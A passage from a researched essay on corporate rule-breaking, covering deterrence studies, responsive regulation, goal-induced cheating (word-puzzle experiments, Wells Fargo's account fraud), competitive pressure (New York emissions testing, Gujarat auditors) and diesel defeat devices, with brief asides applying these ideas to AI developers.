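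On average, the executives put the chance of federal detection at 76 percent and the chance of then losing all federal funding at 42 percent. The median rating for that loss was 5. An executive with these views would have an expected penalty of 0.76 × 0.42 × 5, or about 1.6. Braithwaite and Makkai added up each executive's figures for all five sanctions and compared the total with the home's compliance.

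The total was almost unrelated to compliance, with a correlation of 0.02 when the executives rated their own homes and -0.01 when government inspectors rated them. Only the perceived chance of detection by the state government, not the federal government, was correlated with better compliance. That correlation was only about 0.1, and it was no longer statistically significant in the fullest version of the model.

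Braithwaite and Makkai then tested eight ways the model might still hold. They looked, for instance, at executives who said they had thought about the legal consequences, less emotional executives, owners, profit-making homes, and standards that cost different amounts to meet. They also checked whether fear stops making a difference above a certain level. They found only scattered effects. Among executives who owned their nursing homes, even the prospect of a year in jail for the owner had no significant effect.

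This is a serious failure in a setting that should have favoured the model, but it is limited evidence about deliberate violations. The inspectors recorded every failure to meet a standard, whether or not anybody had chosen it. A nurse who forgets to close a curtain has violated a resident's privacy, and the director's fear of losing funds does little to prevent that. Older buildings did worse, partly because they are harder to keep in line with fire and safety standards. If most failures came from neglect or lack of money, expected penalties could strongly influence the few deliberate ones without noticeably changing the total. Braithwaite and Makkai also had no direct measure of what a home gained by violating a standard, and many executives were guessing when they estimated the cost of compliance.

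Experiments with hypothetical cases, called vignettes, come closer to deliberate lawbreaking. In one that Simpson and the criminologist Raymond Paternoster published in 1996, participants, mainly business students, read about a manager who breaks the law for the firm, for example by fixing prices, paying a bribe or exceeding a pollution limit. The researchers varied circumstances such as the firm's finances and whether a superior had ordered the act. Participants said how wrong the act was, how likely they would be to do the same, and what they thought would happen to them if they did.

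Participants who thought the act seriously wrong were unwilling to commit it, and what they stood to gain or lose made hardly any difference. Those with weaker objections were less willing when they expected punishment or disapproval. This suggests that penalties mostly influence people whose conscience would not have stopped them. However, an earlier test by Braithwaite and Makkai did not find that deterrence worked better on executives who believed less strongly in the standards.

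In a later study, *An Empirical Assessment of Corporate Environmental Crime-Control Strategies*, Simpson, Gibbs and colleagues (2013) gave two groups of practising managers vignettes about two environmental offences. The managers were less willing to offend when legal sanctions were credible, and when discovery by people who mattered to them within the firm was more likely and more serious. If managers care this much about their colleagues' opinion, one of the main deterrents is missing in a firm where colleagues approve of the violation.

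### Whether managers need to calculate

Vaughan mainly objects that the vignette studies assume what they are meant to test. The researchers tell participants that the act is a violation and make its costs and benefits clear, which seldom happens at work. Participants also have no boss waiting for an answer, no loyalty to the organization in the story and no salary that depends on it.

Vaughan argues that managers in real organizations weigh a few important considerations and mostly follow established routines. The division of labour can even prevent them from seeing that they are breaking a rule, because each person's task is legitimate and only the combination is illegal. Vaughan draws on her study of the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers and managers had come to accept a dangerous fault as normal.

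The objection considerably weakens the evidence from the experiments. They show that people can weigh a penalty when researchers tell them the odds of punishment, but not that people would think of it on an ordinary working day. The missing pressures could also bias the answers in either direction. A manager might ignore a distant fine when a deadline is close, or might take a real threat of prison much more seriously than one in a questionnaire.

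But nobody told the paper mill managers their odds of being fined, and violations still fell after a neighbouring mill paid a fine. The basic rule predicts how behaviour changes with the expected penalty, and behaviour can change this way without anyone multiplying a probability by a fine. A manager who hears about a neighbour's fine might just tell the staff to look after the treatment equipment. The rule would then predict the change correctly but describe the manager's thinking poorly.

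The point about people who break rules unknowingly also matters less for deliberate violations. Somebody who falsifies a log has at least considered that an inspector might read it, but may still badly misjudge the risk or stop thinking about it once the log looks convincing.

Vaughan accepts that many decisions to break rules may fit the calculating model, but objects that researchers have seldom observed such decisions being made. So regulators can still reasonably expect more violations if they stop punishing them, but they can't use the model to work out exactly how large a fine would be enough to deter firms.

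Punishment may also deter the offender less than it deters others. Vaughan cites research that followed white-collar offenders for ten and a half years after prison and found that their sentences had not deterred them from offending again. Another study, of repeat offences by companies, found only weak support for deterrence. Shimshack and Ward's results fit this pattern, since most of the benefit of a fine came from mills other than the one fined.

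### From persuasion to severe sanctions

A regulator often can't tell in advance whether a firm is calculating, careless or confused about the rules. In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, John Braithwaite and the law professor Ian Ayres therefore proposed that the regulator start with persuasion and become harsher only if the firm fails to cooperate.

They pictured the available measures as a pyramid, with the mildest and most frequent at the bottom. If the chemical plant exceeds its solvent limit, an inspector first explains the problem and asks for a correction. If the managers do nothing, the regulator sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine, then prosecutes. At the top, it suspends the plant's licence and finally revokes it. If the managers start to cooperate, the regulator goes back to milder measures.

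A careless or confused firm will usually correct the problem early, which saves the regulator the cost of a prosecution. A calculating firm also has a reason to cooperate, provided it believes the regulator will impose its most severe penalty if necessary. Losing a licence also stops the illegal conduct, whereas a firm can pay a fine and continue.

Starting gently may also help because a punitive approach sometimes reduced compliance in past studies, according to a review by Grabosky that Vaughan cites. This could happen if managers who were trying to obey resent being treated as criminals and stop making the effort. Schell-Busey and colleagues also say responsive regulation resembles their own recommendation to combine several measures. But their results do not directly test the pyramid, because it applies measures in a sequence that depends on how the firm behaves.

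Orders and notices without a fine had no detectable effect on the paper mills, but this may not be evidence against the pyramid. Of the 23 authorities in the study, 18 issued formal orders to the mills for the pollution in question and only eight imposed fines, so many managers may have had good reason to think that nothing would follow an order. If so, the result shows what happens when a regulator uses only the lower levels of the pyramid.

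Punishing firms exposes an agency to pressure from industry, politicians and local communities (Shimshack and Ward, 2018), so regulators may hold back from severe sanctions. The pressure is likely to be strongest when the firm is a large employer. A firm that expects the agency to give in has little reason to respond to its warnings.

Responsive regulation also depends on repeated contact, because the regulator has to detect the violation, ask for a correction and check whether the firm has made one. Persuasion comes too late if a single breach has already done the damage or given the firm what it wanted. A developer that had completed a forbidden training run, for example, would already have the model when the regulator's warning arrived. To enforce a rule against this kind of breach, a regulator would have to inspect before anyone reported a problem, and start with a severe sanction if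 it found that the breach was deliberate.

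## Targets that cannot be met lawfully

A manager who knows the odds of a fine may still break a rule because missing a target looks worse. Criminologists use the term "strain" for the pressure people feel when they have to reach a goal and cannot do so by permitted means.

The idea comes from *Social Structure and Anomie* (1938), in which the American sociologist Robert Merton argued that American culture urged everybody to become rich but left many people without a lawful way to do it. Most people keep to lawful means anyway. Some keep working without hoping for success, some drop out, and some reject both the goal and the rules. Others pursue the goal by forbidden means, which Merton called innovation.

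Merton wanted to explain crime among the poor, but firms also have goals that they can't easily give up, such as growth or survival, and they may lack lawful means of reaching them. Vaughan applied his theory to Revco, an American drugstore chain, in a 1983 book. Revco executives had sent false claims to Ohio's Medicaid programme to recover money that the programme had refused to pay. Firms also divide their goals into targets for branches and individuals, so some employees can be under severe strain while the firm as a whole prospers.

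Strain differs from greed and ordinary ambition. Suppose headquarters orders the chemical plant to make 1,000 tonnes a month, but the plant can make only 800 without exceeding its solvent limit. A manager under strain can't lawfully make 1,000 tonnes and would lose the job for making 800. An ambitious manager tries for 1,000 but settles for 800, while a greedy manager exceeds the limit whenever that is profitable. Lowering the target to 800 would stop the manager under strain from exceeding the limit, but not the greedy one.

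An economist could explain strain with the basic rule by counting the saved job as part of the gain, much as Coffee did with the middle manager who faced dismissal. The two explanations therefore overlap. To separate them, researchers need to study a goal that people care about even when no money or job depends on it.

### Word puzzles with a quota

Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma, in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (2004), created such a goal in a laboratory. In each of seven rounds, 154 undergraduates had one minute to make as many English words as possible from a new set of seven letters. The researchers told one group only to do their best. A second group had a goal of nine words per round, which matched the top tenth of performances in a pilot study. A third group had the same goal and could keep $2 for each round in which they met it. The first two groups received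 a flat $10.

Afterwards the students checked their own work with dictionaries and ticked a box for each round to show whether they had made nine valid words. The experimenters left the room, and the students put their workbooks and answer sheets in separate sealed boxes, so lying seemed safe. But an extra final round had used a different set of letters for each student, which let the researchers match each answer sheet to a workbook without learning anyone's name.

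| | Do your best | Goal, no reward | Goal with reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 57 | 44 | 53 |
| Valid words per round | 5.46 | 5.83 | 6.17 |
| Students who falsely claimed nine words at least once | 10.5% | 22.7% | 30.2% |
| False claims in rounds with eight valid words | 15% | 34% | 48% |

Students with a goal made more false claims, especially when they had narrowly missed it. Students who lied about missing the goal in some rounds and admitted it in others averaged 7.5 valid words in the rounds they lied about and 5 in the rounds they admitted missing. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that a small lie is easier to justify and that a narrow miss is more painful to admit.

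The evidence that a goal leads to lying even without money is weaker than it looks in the table. The difference between the unpaid goal and no goal was significant on a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in only one direction, but would have missed the usual threshold on a two-sided test. The difference between the paid and unpaid goals was not significant, so the experiment can't show how much the money added.

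Some false claims may also have been honest mistakes, since a student with eight valid words and one doubtful one could have ticked the box in good faith. The researchers reasoned that careless students should understate their results as often as they overstate them, but found that students with goals overstated significantly more often. Carelessness is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, though wrongly accepting a ninth word can only cause overstatement.

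Most students were honest even in the paid group, and only one took a dollar without first claiming to have earned it. People seem to find it easier to take unearned money once they have written down a false result. The students could not lose a job for missing the goal or be punished for lying, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often employees would cheat at work.

Employees usually face one target after another. Welsh and Ordóñez (2014), in *The dark side of consecutive high performance goals*, studied this over several rounds, comparing high, low, rising and falling goals with an instruction to do one's best. According to Quartz's *Setting too many stretch goals can backfire on managers*, the participants were 159 undergraduates working for money. More participants cheated when they had high goals, and the effect grew with the number of high goals in a row. Starting with a very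 high goal also increased cheating, even when later goals were lower.

Welsh and Ordóñez attribute this to depletion, meaning that repeated effort wears down self-control. That part of the explanation is doubtful, because in 2016 23 laboratories jointly tried to reproduce a standard depletion effect and found almost no effect. The pattern of cheating could have another cause, such as students growing used to lying or resenting goals they kept missing.

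### How middle managers pass the pressure down

*Middle Managers and Corruptive Routine Translation* (den Nieuwenboer, Vieira da Cunha and Treviño, 2017) describes deception in a new sales unit at a large telecommunications firm, where workers, unlike students in a laboratory, had bosses. One of the researchers had gone there to study a computer system and noticed the deception by accident. According to Penn State's *Middle managers may turn to unethical behavior to face unrealistic expectations*, this researcher spent 273 days following workers and 20 days observing middle managers over 15 months, and held 105 formal interviews.

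Top managers wanted to move sales from staff who visited customers to staff who worked at desks, because each customer contact by the visiting staff cost $225 more. They set the desk staff targets for sales, calls to customers and written sales plans. The desk staff had too little training, too few customers and too little time to meet them. Most wanted to give up, and some protested to their managers. The middle managers' own pay depended on their staff's results, but the researchers did not see them push back against the targets.

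Ethical Systems' *Middle Meddling* describes how the managers instead found ways to make the numbers look right. They counted internal calls and emails as sales calls, and some of them recorded calls that never took place. They took credit for sales by the visiting staff. They told some employees to copy the same sales plan for several customers, because they knew hardly anybody would check. Managers rewarded staff who went along and publicly shamed those who were reluctant.

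Top management set the target, middle managers worked out how to fake meeting it, and their subordinates did the faking. Den Nieuwenboer told Insurance Journal's *How Middle Managers Coerce Employees into Deceiving Upper Management* (2017) that top management had made a big mistake in not checking whether the reported work had happened. As a result, the firm believed the desk unit was succeeding and cut the visiting sales staff, which damaged a sales channel that worked.

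The employees deceived their own firm and the firm lost by it, so this was not strictly corporate crime. But the case shows how a target can lead employees to organize falsification that nobody at the top ordered. The same method would work against a regulator if the false numbers went into an official report.

### Wells Fargo's sales goals

The case of the American bank Wells Fargo was much larger and had victims outside the firm. From 2002 to 2016, employees of its retail division, the Community Bank, opened accounts and ordered cards for customers without their consent. Some forged signatures, and some moved customers' money into the new accounts to make them look active. The bank admitted this in 2020, according to the Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion*.

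Much of the detail comes from Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which the bank's independent directors commissioned from a law firm. The firm conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents. *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017), a commentary on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, criticized the report as only nominally independent. The report's account of the sales system is consistent with what the bank later admitted to prosecutors, but its account of what the directors knew deserves more suspicion.

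Carrie Tolstedt, the head of the Community Bank, and Matthew Raphaelson, its head of strategy and finance, were responsible for the sales goals, which rose almost every year. They often knew that the plans were out of reach. Staff called them "50/50 plans" because the leaders expected only half the regions to succeed. Earlier misconduct also raised the goals, since each year's target started from the previous year's sales. If a branch had sold 1,000 accounts, including 200 that nobody wanted, a 5 percent increase meant it had to make 1,050 sales to the same customers.

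Managers ranked branches and districts against one another in daily reports. Some called their staff several times a day to ask about sales. In Los Angeles, district managers in costume formed a line, and each branch manager had to run past them to a whiteboard and report the number of sales. A banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day in early 2012 could earn an extra $250 per quarter, and one who made 13 could earn $800.

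Employees who missed their goals could expect criticism and poor reviews. Witnesses said the bank sometimes transferred or dismissed them, though the investigators did not establish how often. According to InvestmentNews, the bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), alleged that managers threatened some employees with a transfer to a branch where someone had been shot dead. The OCC also said the bank was better at detecting employees who missed their goals than employees who cheated. In 2012, an employee complained to Tolstedt's office that staff would lose their jobs either for missing the goals or for getting caught cheating to meet them. Cheating may therefore have been the safer choice for an individual, even with no bonus at stake.

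The employees' own explanations fit this. The law firm reviewed the records of 1,341 investigations that had ended in an employee's dismissal or resignation. The employees often blamed pressure to sell and seldom mentioned bonuses. They had an obvious reason to prefer that excuse, but branch-level managers rarely said that a superior had explicitly told them to cheat, even though that would have been a better one.

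Consultants identified about 1.5 million deposit accounts that Wells Fargo staff might have opened and funded with customers' money without permission between May 2011 and July 2015. Including other products, the total was as high as 2.1 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report*. These are upper estimates because the consultants could not tell from the data which customers had agreed. The bank dismissed about 5,300 employees for sales violations between January 2011 and March 2016.

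It is harder to show that the goals caused the misconduct. Allegations rose from 288 in the second quarter of 2007 to 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013 as the goals became harder, then fell after the bank eased them. The share of new accounts that received a real deposit fell from about 90 percent in 2005 to below 80 percent in 2012, then rose above 95 percent by 2016. But the bank also increased its monitoring from 2013, after a newspaper exposed the practices, so scrutiny may have contributed as much to the improvement as the lower goals did.

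Wells Fargo's January sales campaign offers a better comparison, because the bank raised daily targets while its staff and customers stayed largely the same as in the months before and after. In every year from 2008, the share of new accounts with a real deposit was lower in January than in the average month. Customers may have authorized accounts they didn't use, and they may behave differently after Christmas. Still, the campaign is the closest thing to an experiment in the Wells Fargo evidence, and its results support the strain explanation.

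Wells Fargo itself gained little. Unwanted accounts cost the bank money, and customers paid lasting fees or charges on only 1.7 percent of the accounts that never received a deposit. The bank regularly told investors how many products it sold per household, which was about six, but removing all the suspect accounts would have lowered this figure by at most 0.04 in any quarter. A firm weighing its gain against the penalty would have decided against the practice, so this case is hard to explain without looking at the position of individual employees.

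### What Wells Fargo's leaders knew

Senior managers knew about the cheating long before it became public, as early as 2002 according to the Department of Justice. In 2004 an internal investigator projected 680 cases of sales manipulation for that year, up from 63 in 2000. Also in 2004, Tolstedt warned in an email that rewarding bankers for daily sales alone was "asking for trouble". Regional managers later told Tolstedt and Raphaelson that the goals were producing worthless accounts and misconduct, but the two treated these complaints as haggling over targets or excuses for bad management.

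By late 2013 John Stumpf, the chief executive, knew that the bank was dismissing about 1 percent of the Community Bank's staff every year for sales violations. He took this as good news because it seemed to mean that the other 99 percent were behaving properly. Raphaelson found a similar figure "mind boggling" because it was so low. But the figure included only employees the bank had caught, and the bank dismissed about another 1 percent each year.

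According to the Wells Fargo report, the directors knew less. A presentation to the board's risk committee in May 2015 gave a figure of 230 dismissals, although the committee had asked for the total across the Community Bank. The directors say they learned the figure of 5,300 dismissals only from the settlements with regulators in September 2016. They had a strong motive to say so, but the missing total in the presentation supports their account.

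The OCC (2020) charged five executives, alleging that their failures had let the misconduct continue until October 2016. Tolstedt paid $17 million to settle (Reg Report, *$17 million fine assessed against former head of Well Fargo's community bank*, 2023). The OCC (2025) found that Claudia Russ Anderson, the Community Bank's senior risk officer, had known that the goals were unreasonable and had failed to challenge them properly.

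Tolstedt and Stumpf wanted the sales, knew that the pressure produced forgeries, and kept the pressure on while dismissing the forgers, but none of this evidence shows that they wanted employees to forge signatures. The employees' violations were clearly deliberate. Whether the leaders' violations were also deliberate depends on how much of the cheating they accepted as a side effect of the sales model. The Department of Justice concluded that the leaders of the Community Bank saw the cheating roughly as an acceptable side effect.

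### The dispute over goal setting

The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, who developed the modern theory of goal setting, reject the idea that demanding goals are generally dangerous. Hundreds of experiments have found that people perform better with specific, difficult goals than when they just try their best. *Goals Gone Wild*, a 2009 paper by Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, argued that researchers had overstated these benefits and neglected the harm. It cited Sears, where car repair staff were told to bring in $147 an hour and then charged customers for unnecessary repairs.

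Locke and Latham replied that such stories are anecdotes. They accepted the word-puzzle experiment but asked whether its result was typical. Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009), in *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild*, conceded that the result was not typical. They said this was because most experiments on goals give participants no chance to cheat.

That answer is convincing but limited. A thousand experiments that gave people no opportunity to cheat do not show whether goals are safe or dangerous. Locke and Latham are also right that famous scandals cannot show how often targets lead to fraud.

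Locke and Latham also say that difficult goals improve performance only if people are committed to them and can reach them. On this view, Wells Fargo's "50/50 plans" misapplied the theory. The two sides disagree less about impossible goals than about whether managers can reliably tell a difficult goal from an impossible one. The bank's regional managers could tell the difference, but their superiors did not believe them.

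As safeguards, Locke and Latham recommend control systems, a chief executive who sets an ethical example, and the dismissal of offenders however much money they bring in. Wells Fargo dismissed about 5,300 offenders, but the misconduct continued. Their replacements faced the same target, and high turnover meant that new employees were always arriving. This shows that punishing individuals is a poor substitute for changing the target, though it doesn't refute the full set of safeguards, since the bank's controls were weak.

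### Why successful firms offend

In *Why "Good" Firms Do Bad Things* (2010), a study of large American manufacturing companies in the 1990s, Yuri Mishina and colleagues found that companies were more likely to act illegally when they had performed unusually well compared with their own past and their competitors, and when investors had high expectations of them. This is evidence against the simple idea that strain comes from a lack of lawful means, which predicts that struggling firms offend more than prosperous ones.

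One explanation is that success raises the target. A company that has grown by 20 percent a year may find that investors treat 20 percent as normal, and its managers may fear a sharp fall in the share price if they report 12. They are then under strain even though 12 percent would be good growth for most companies. Wells Fargo fits this description. Its Community Bank had an excellent record and usually produced more than half of the company's revenue, and the division's leaders feared that easing the pressure would end the growth.

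Another explanation is that success makes managers overconfident, and they come to think they won't get caught or that ordinary rules are for lesser firms. This explanation doesn't involve strain, but the two are hard to separate in company-level data. Strain theory also becomes impossible to test if it attributes failing firms' offences to desperation and thriving firms' offences to high expectations, because it can then explain any offence afterwards. To avoid this, researchers have to measure the gap between the target and what people could lawfully achieve before they look at who broke the rules. The "50/50 plans" are useful evidence because the bank's own leaders recognized that gap in advance.

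### Which targets make violations likelier

A hard target alone is probably not enough to make people cheat. If they can miss it without much harm, they can report the shortfall instead. The most dangerous targets are those that people cannot meet lawfully, cannot renegotiate and cannot miss without serious harm. Volkswagen's emissions target and a capability deadline at an AI developer would each qualify only if all three conditions were true.

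All-or-nothing targets also encourage lying, because somebody who falls just short gains a lot from a small lie. The students who lied most were those with eight words, just short of the target. The temptation is greater if people produce their own numbers and nobody checks them, as at the telecommunications firm. The problem gets worse if managers raise the target each year from an inflated base, because somebody who cheats once has to cheat more the next year or explain a sudden drop.

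The kind of goal may also matter. Welsh, Bush and colleagues (2019), in *Reconceptualizing goal setting's dark side*, found that goals for learning how to do a task reduced unethical behaviour without reducing performance, whereas goals for results did more harm as they became more difficult. Commitment to a goal may make cheating more likely, since employees who do not care about a target have little reason to cheat for it. Welsh, Baer and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated to disengage*, treat commitment as a condition for high goals to loosen people's moral judgement, though it also makes such goals effective.

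Most of this evidence concerns junior employees who falsify results for their superiors. It applies less to senior executives who decide to deceive a regulator, because executives can often change a target that their staff cannot. Executives face similar pressure only when someone outside the firm sets the target, such as investors, lenders or a competitor that is pulling ahead.

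## Competitors who cheat

People often blame competition for corporate lawbreaking, though the word covers three different pressures. Take the chemical plant again, which can stay within its solvent limit only by running an expensive treatment unit:

- *Thin margins.* The price of the plant's product has fallen so far that treatment would wipe out the profit. The plant would be in trouble even if every competitor obeyed the law.
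- *Fear of losing customers.* Treatment would raise the plant's price, and buyers would move to a cheaper supplier. That supplier may be perfectly law-abiding and simply have lower costs.
- *Belief that rivals already break the rule.* The manager thinks that competing plants discharge untreated solvent and charge less because of it.

These pressures often occur together, but they call for different remedies. A manager who cheats only because competitors seem to cheat might stop if shown proof that they comply, but that proof would not help a plant that cannot afford treatment.

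### A payoff table for two firms

Suppose firms A and B sell the same chemical, and each earns $10 million a year if both obey. If only one of them skips treatment, it undercuts the other and earns $14 million, while the other earns $2 million. If both skip it, neither wins customers from the other, and each earns $11 million because competition forces them to pass most of the saving on to buyers. A firm that cheats also has an expected penalty of $6 million. After subtracting it, the payoffs in millions of dollars are:

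| | B obeys | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A obeys** | A 10, B 10 | A 2, B 8 |
| **A cheats** | A 8, B 2 | A 5, B 5 |

If B obeys, A earns 10 by obeying and 8 by cheating, so A obeys. If B cheats, A earns 2 by obeying and 5 by cheating, so A cheats. The same holds for B. The firms can therefore settle into both obeying or both cheating, because neither gains by changing course alone. Both firms earn more when both obey.

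A usually has to guess what B is doing. If A thinks B will cheat with probability q, A expects 10 − 8q from obeying and 8 − 3q from cheating, so A does better by cheating when q is above 40 percent. A false rumour that B is cheating could be enough to make A break the rule, which would give B a real reason to do the same.

The outcome changes if a firm that cheats alone wins so many customers that it earns 12 after the expected penalty, instead of 8. A then does better by cheating whatever B does, since 12 is more than 10 and 5 is more than 2. The same is true for B, so both firms cheat and earn 5 each, half of what they would earn if both obeyed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Proof that B is honest no longer gives A a reason to obey, because A earns the most by cheating while B obeys. A higher penalty would. If the expected penalty rose from $6 million to $10 million, obeying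 would be the better choice in both versions of the table, whatever the rival did.

Both structures also appear in models of races between AI developers. When every firm is cheating, an outsider has difficulty telling them apart, because they differ in what a firm would do if its rivals obeyed the rules.

### Smog tests in New York

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied a market in which customers want the firm to break the rule. They analysed 28 million vehicle emission tests by 11,423 licensed private facilities, mostly garages, in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages could not compete on price, but they could attract customers by passing cars that should fail. Owners whose car failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the next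 year, and a regular customer's repairs are worth far more than the test fee.

The researchers measured competition by counting the other testing facilities within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks. The average was 1.6. They then compared pass rates, allowing for each car's make, model, age and mileage, the year of the test and the neighbourhood.

Each additional competitor raised the pass rate by 0.089 percentage points. Only about 7 percent of cars failed, so a little over one in a hundred of the cars that would have failed now passed. The first competitor seems to have had about three times this effect. Bennett and colleagues estimated that there were at least 39,000 more passes over the four years than there would have been if no garage had had a competitor so close.

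Higher pass rates could have an innocent cause, such as better-maintained cars in busy districts. The researchers therefore looked at 442 facilities that test only their own organization's vehicles, such as those of a city government or a university, and so have no customers to lose. Pass rates at these facilities fell by about 0.8 points for each neighbour, which a lack of competition would not explain. Fleet vehicles in crowded areas may be in worse condition, and if so these facilities are an imperfect comparison.

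A comparison by age of car is more convincing. The testing rules made it easier for mechanics to hide a fault in cars from model year 2000 or earlier than in newer ones. Each competitor raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on that of the newer ones. Honest testing seems unlikely to produce this pattern. Competition also had no detectable effect on the pass rate of luxury cars, whose owners seldom switch garages.

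Bennett and colleagues still do not claim to have proved cause and effect, since owners choose where to open a garage and mechanics who work close together may teach each other tricks. They also describe new garages as leading a "race to the bottom", which seems too strong. New garages did respond more to competitors than established garages did, but with no competitors nearby, their pass rate was about one percentage point lower than that of established garages. By the study's estimates, new garages would be more lenient only with more than four competitors within two blocks, and few garages had that many.

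The study is good evidence that fear of losing customers leads firms to break rules. It can't show whether garages cheated because they believed their neighbours did, because the researchers counted neighbours without knowing which were honest. Nearby competition also seems to explain only a small part of the cheating. The 39,000 extra passes equal about 2 percent of the tests that cars failed. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York estimated that garages fraudulently pass 20 to 50 percent of the cars that should fail, though most of them examined an older test that was easier to manipulate. Competition may explain more of the cheating than the 2 percent figure suggests, since a garage with no competitor within two blocks may still worry about one a mile away.

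### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Unlike the New York evidence, the evidence from the Indian state of Gujarat comes from an experiment, in which researchers changed the market for pollution audits. The state's industrial plants had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure their pollution, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client, much like a garage that failed a car.

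*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial of a different arrangement. According to 3ie, the trial covered 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, with 233 in the new system and the rest in the old one. In the new system, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant and paid the auditor a flat fee from a central pool. Independent agencies then repeated some of the measurements, and auditors did not know in advance which reports the agencies would check. In the second year, auditors also received a bonus for accurate reports.

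Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were typically higher. Under the new system, they reported more truthfully and falsely declared far fewer plants compliant, and the plants reduced their pollution.

Random assignment makes this stronger evidence of cause and effect than the New York study. But the new system removed the competition for clients and added checks and a bonus at the same time, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. The plants' response also fits the calculating model, since a truthful report makes punishment more likely. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, the state regulator had approved the changes and was part of the study team, so plants might respond less where the regulator has no interest in the results.

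### Truck engines that passed the test

In October 1998, seven companies that made 95 percent of the heavy diesel engines sold in the United States settled charges of fitting them with defeat devices. A defeat device is a part or software that weakens a vehicle's emission controls outside official tests. The Department of Justice's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement with Diesel Engine Industry* (1998) reports that 1.3 million engines allegedly had the devices. The companies agreed to pay an $83.4 million civil penalty and spend more than $900 million on cleaner engines, recalls and other projects.

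The US District Court for the District of Columbia's 2002 opinion in *United States of America v. Caterpillar, Inc* describes the EPA's allegation that, from 1987 to 1998, diesel engine manufacturers' software used one fuel-injection timing during the agency's test and another on the highway. The EPA alleged that the highway timing saved fuel but raised emissions of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, to two or three times the limit. The California Air Resources Board's *ARB Reaches Settlement with Six Diesel Manufacturers* also describes the companies accepting dirtier air in exchange for better fuel economy.

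Morriss, Yandle and Dorchak (2004) argue in *Regulating by Litigation* that trucking companies push engine makers to favour fuel economy in all driving conditions that the official test leaves out, because the trucking companies pay for the fuel while other people breathe most of the smog. Caterpillar, one of the seven companies, partly funded their work, but the argument is plausible and the figures support it. The EPA estimated that the practice improved fuel economy by 4 to 8 percent. In 2002 it valued a 2.5 percent increase in fuel use at $3,620 over a truck's life, so a 4 percent saving would be worth about $5,800 to the buyer, compared with a civil penalty of about $64 per engine.

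If only one company had obeyed the rules, its engines would have cost thousands of dollars more to run than its competitors'. When the companies settled, they said they could not remove the devices immediately without making their new engines unmarketable, and the court gave them until October 2002. They had an obvious interest in asking for more time, but their statement is still direct evidence that they feared losing customers.

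It is less clear that each company cheated because the others did. They had similar customers and had to pass the same test, so they could have arrived at similar software independently. In Transport Topics' *'EPA Betrayed Us'*, Margo Oge, a senior EPA official, said the agency first found the problem in one company's engine and then learned from talking to the other companies that it was "not unusual". Her account shows that the practice was common but doesn't explain how it spread.

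Some companies did know about their rivals' engines. According to a congressional staff report cited by Morriss and colleagues, Mercedes-Benz went to the EPA in June 1991 with test data showing that a competitor's engine changed its timing once it had run for longer than the official test. Mercedes-Benz's parent company, Daimler-Benz, and its American truck maker, Freightliner, later said they had asked at a meeting that month whether such timing was legal. According to an unnamed participant quoted in Transport Topics' *Environmental Protection Agency Allegedly Approved 'Defeat Devices'*, officials said it was. The EPA has maintained that it knew nothing until 1997. If the participant is right, Mercedes-Benz may have been in the position of firm A in the first table, willing to obey but wanting to know whether its rivals had to.

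The companies denied breaking the law and settled without admitting liability. They argued that the rules did not clearly forbid the software, since the engines met the limit in the test. That reading was at least partly contested. In a 1972 paper on cars, EPA staff had thought it inappropriate to reject a vehicle for its emissions outside the test, but a memo from the same year described devices intended to "beat the test" as illegal. The settlement is weak evidence of guilt, because the companies needed annual certificates from the EPA to sell engines and could not wait for a trial.

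Other evidence suggests the manufacturers knew they were doing something wrong. When they applied for a certificate, they had to describe any device that changed an engine's emissions in real driving, and Oge said none of them had mentioned these devices. A company that thought its software was lawful would have had little reason to leave it out. The companies replied that the EPA knew about the software anyway. A House committee later called the agency "grossly negligent" for not fixing its test, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *House Report Blasts EPA Over Truck Emissions* (2000). Among legal scholars, Morriss and colleagues see the lawsuit as a way to impose new rules without the usual public procedure, while *Taking Enforcement on its Own Terms* defends it as ordinary enforcement. Some of the companies probably violated the rule deliberately, but the record does not show which.

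What happened next fits the payoff table better. Under the settlement, a company that missed the 2002 deadline could keep selling engines if it paid penalties that matched what its competitors spent on compliance. Caterpillar and Detroit Diesel asked the court for more time. Cummins, another of the seven, had invested in meeting the deadline and wanted its competitors held to it too. It opposed the request because a delay would have put it at a severe competitive disadvantage. The court refused the delay.

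This did not make Cummins reliably law-abiding. In 2024 it agreed to a $1.675 billion settlement over defeat devices in pickup trucks, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Cummins to Spend $2 billion in 'Defeat Device' Settlement* (2024). The EPA found the devices through tests it introduced after the Volkswagen scandal.

### Carmakers that agreed to fall short

Rivals can also break a rule by cooperating. In July 2021 the European Commission found that BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen had colluded to limit how well their diesel cars cleaned their exhaust. The cars injected a fluid that neutralizes nitrogen oxides, and the tank for it took up luggage space. Engineers from the three companies agreed by email and in meetings to keep the tanks small.

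*Colluding against Environmental Regulation* (Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues, 2024) estimates what the companies gained. The average tank held 16 litres, about 13 litres less than a car needed to meet the emission limit on the road. Each extra litre would have cost about €42, and buyers would have paid about €231 to avoid losing luggage space to a tank of the proper size. The Commission ruled on competition law, so the claim that the tanks were too small to comply rests on the researchers' own calculation from road tests and engineering estimates.

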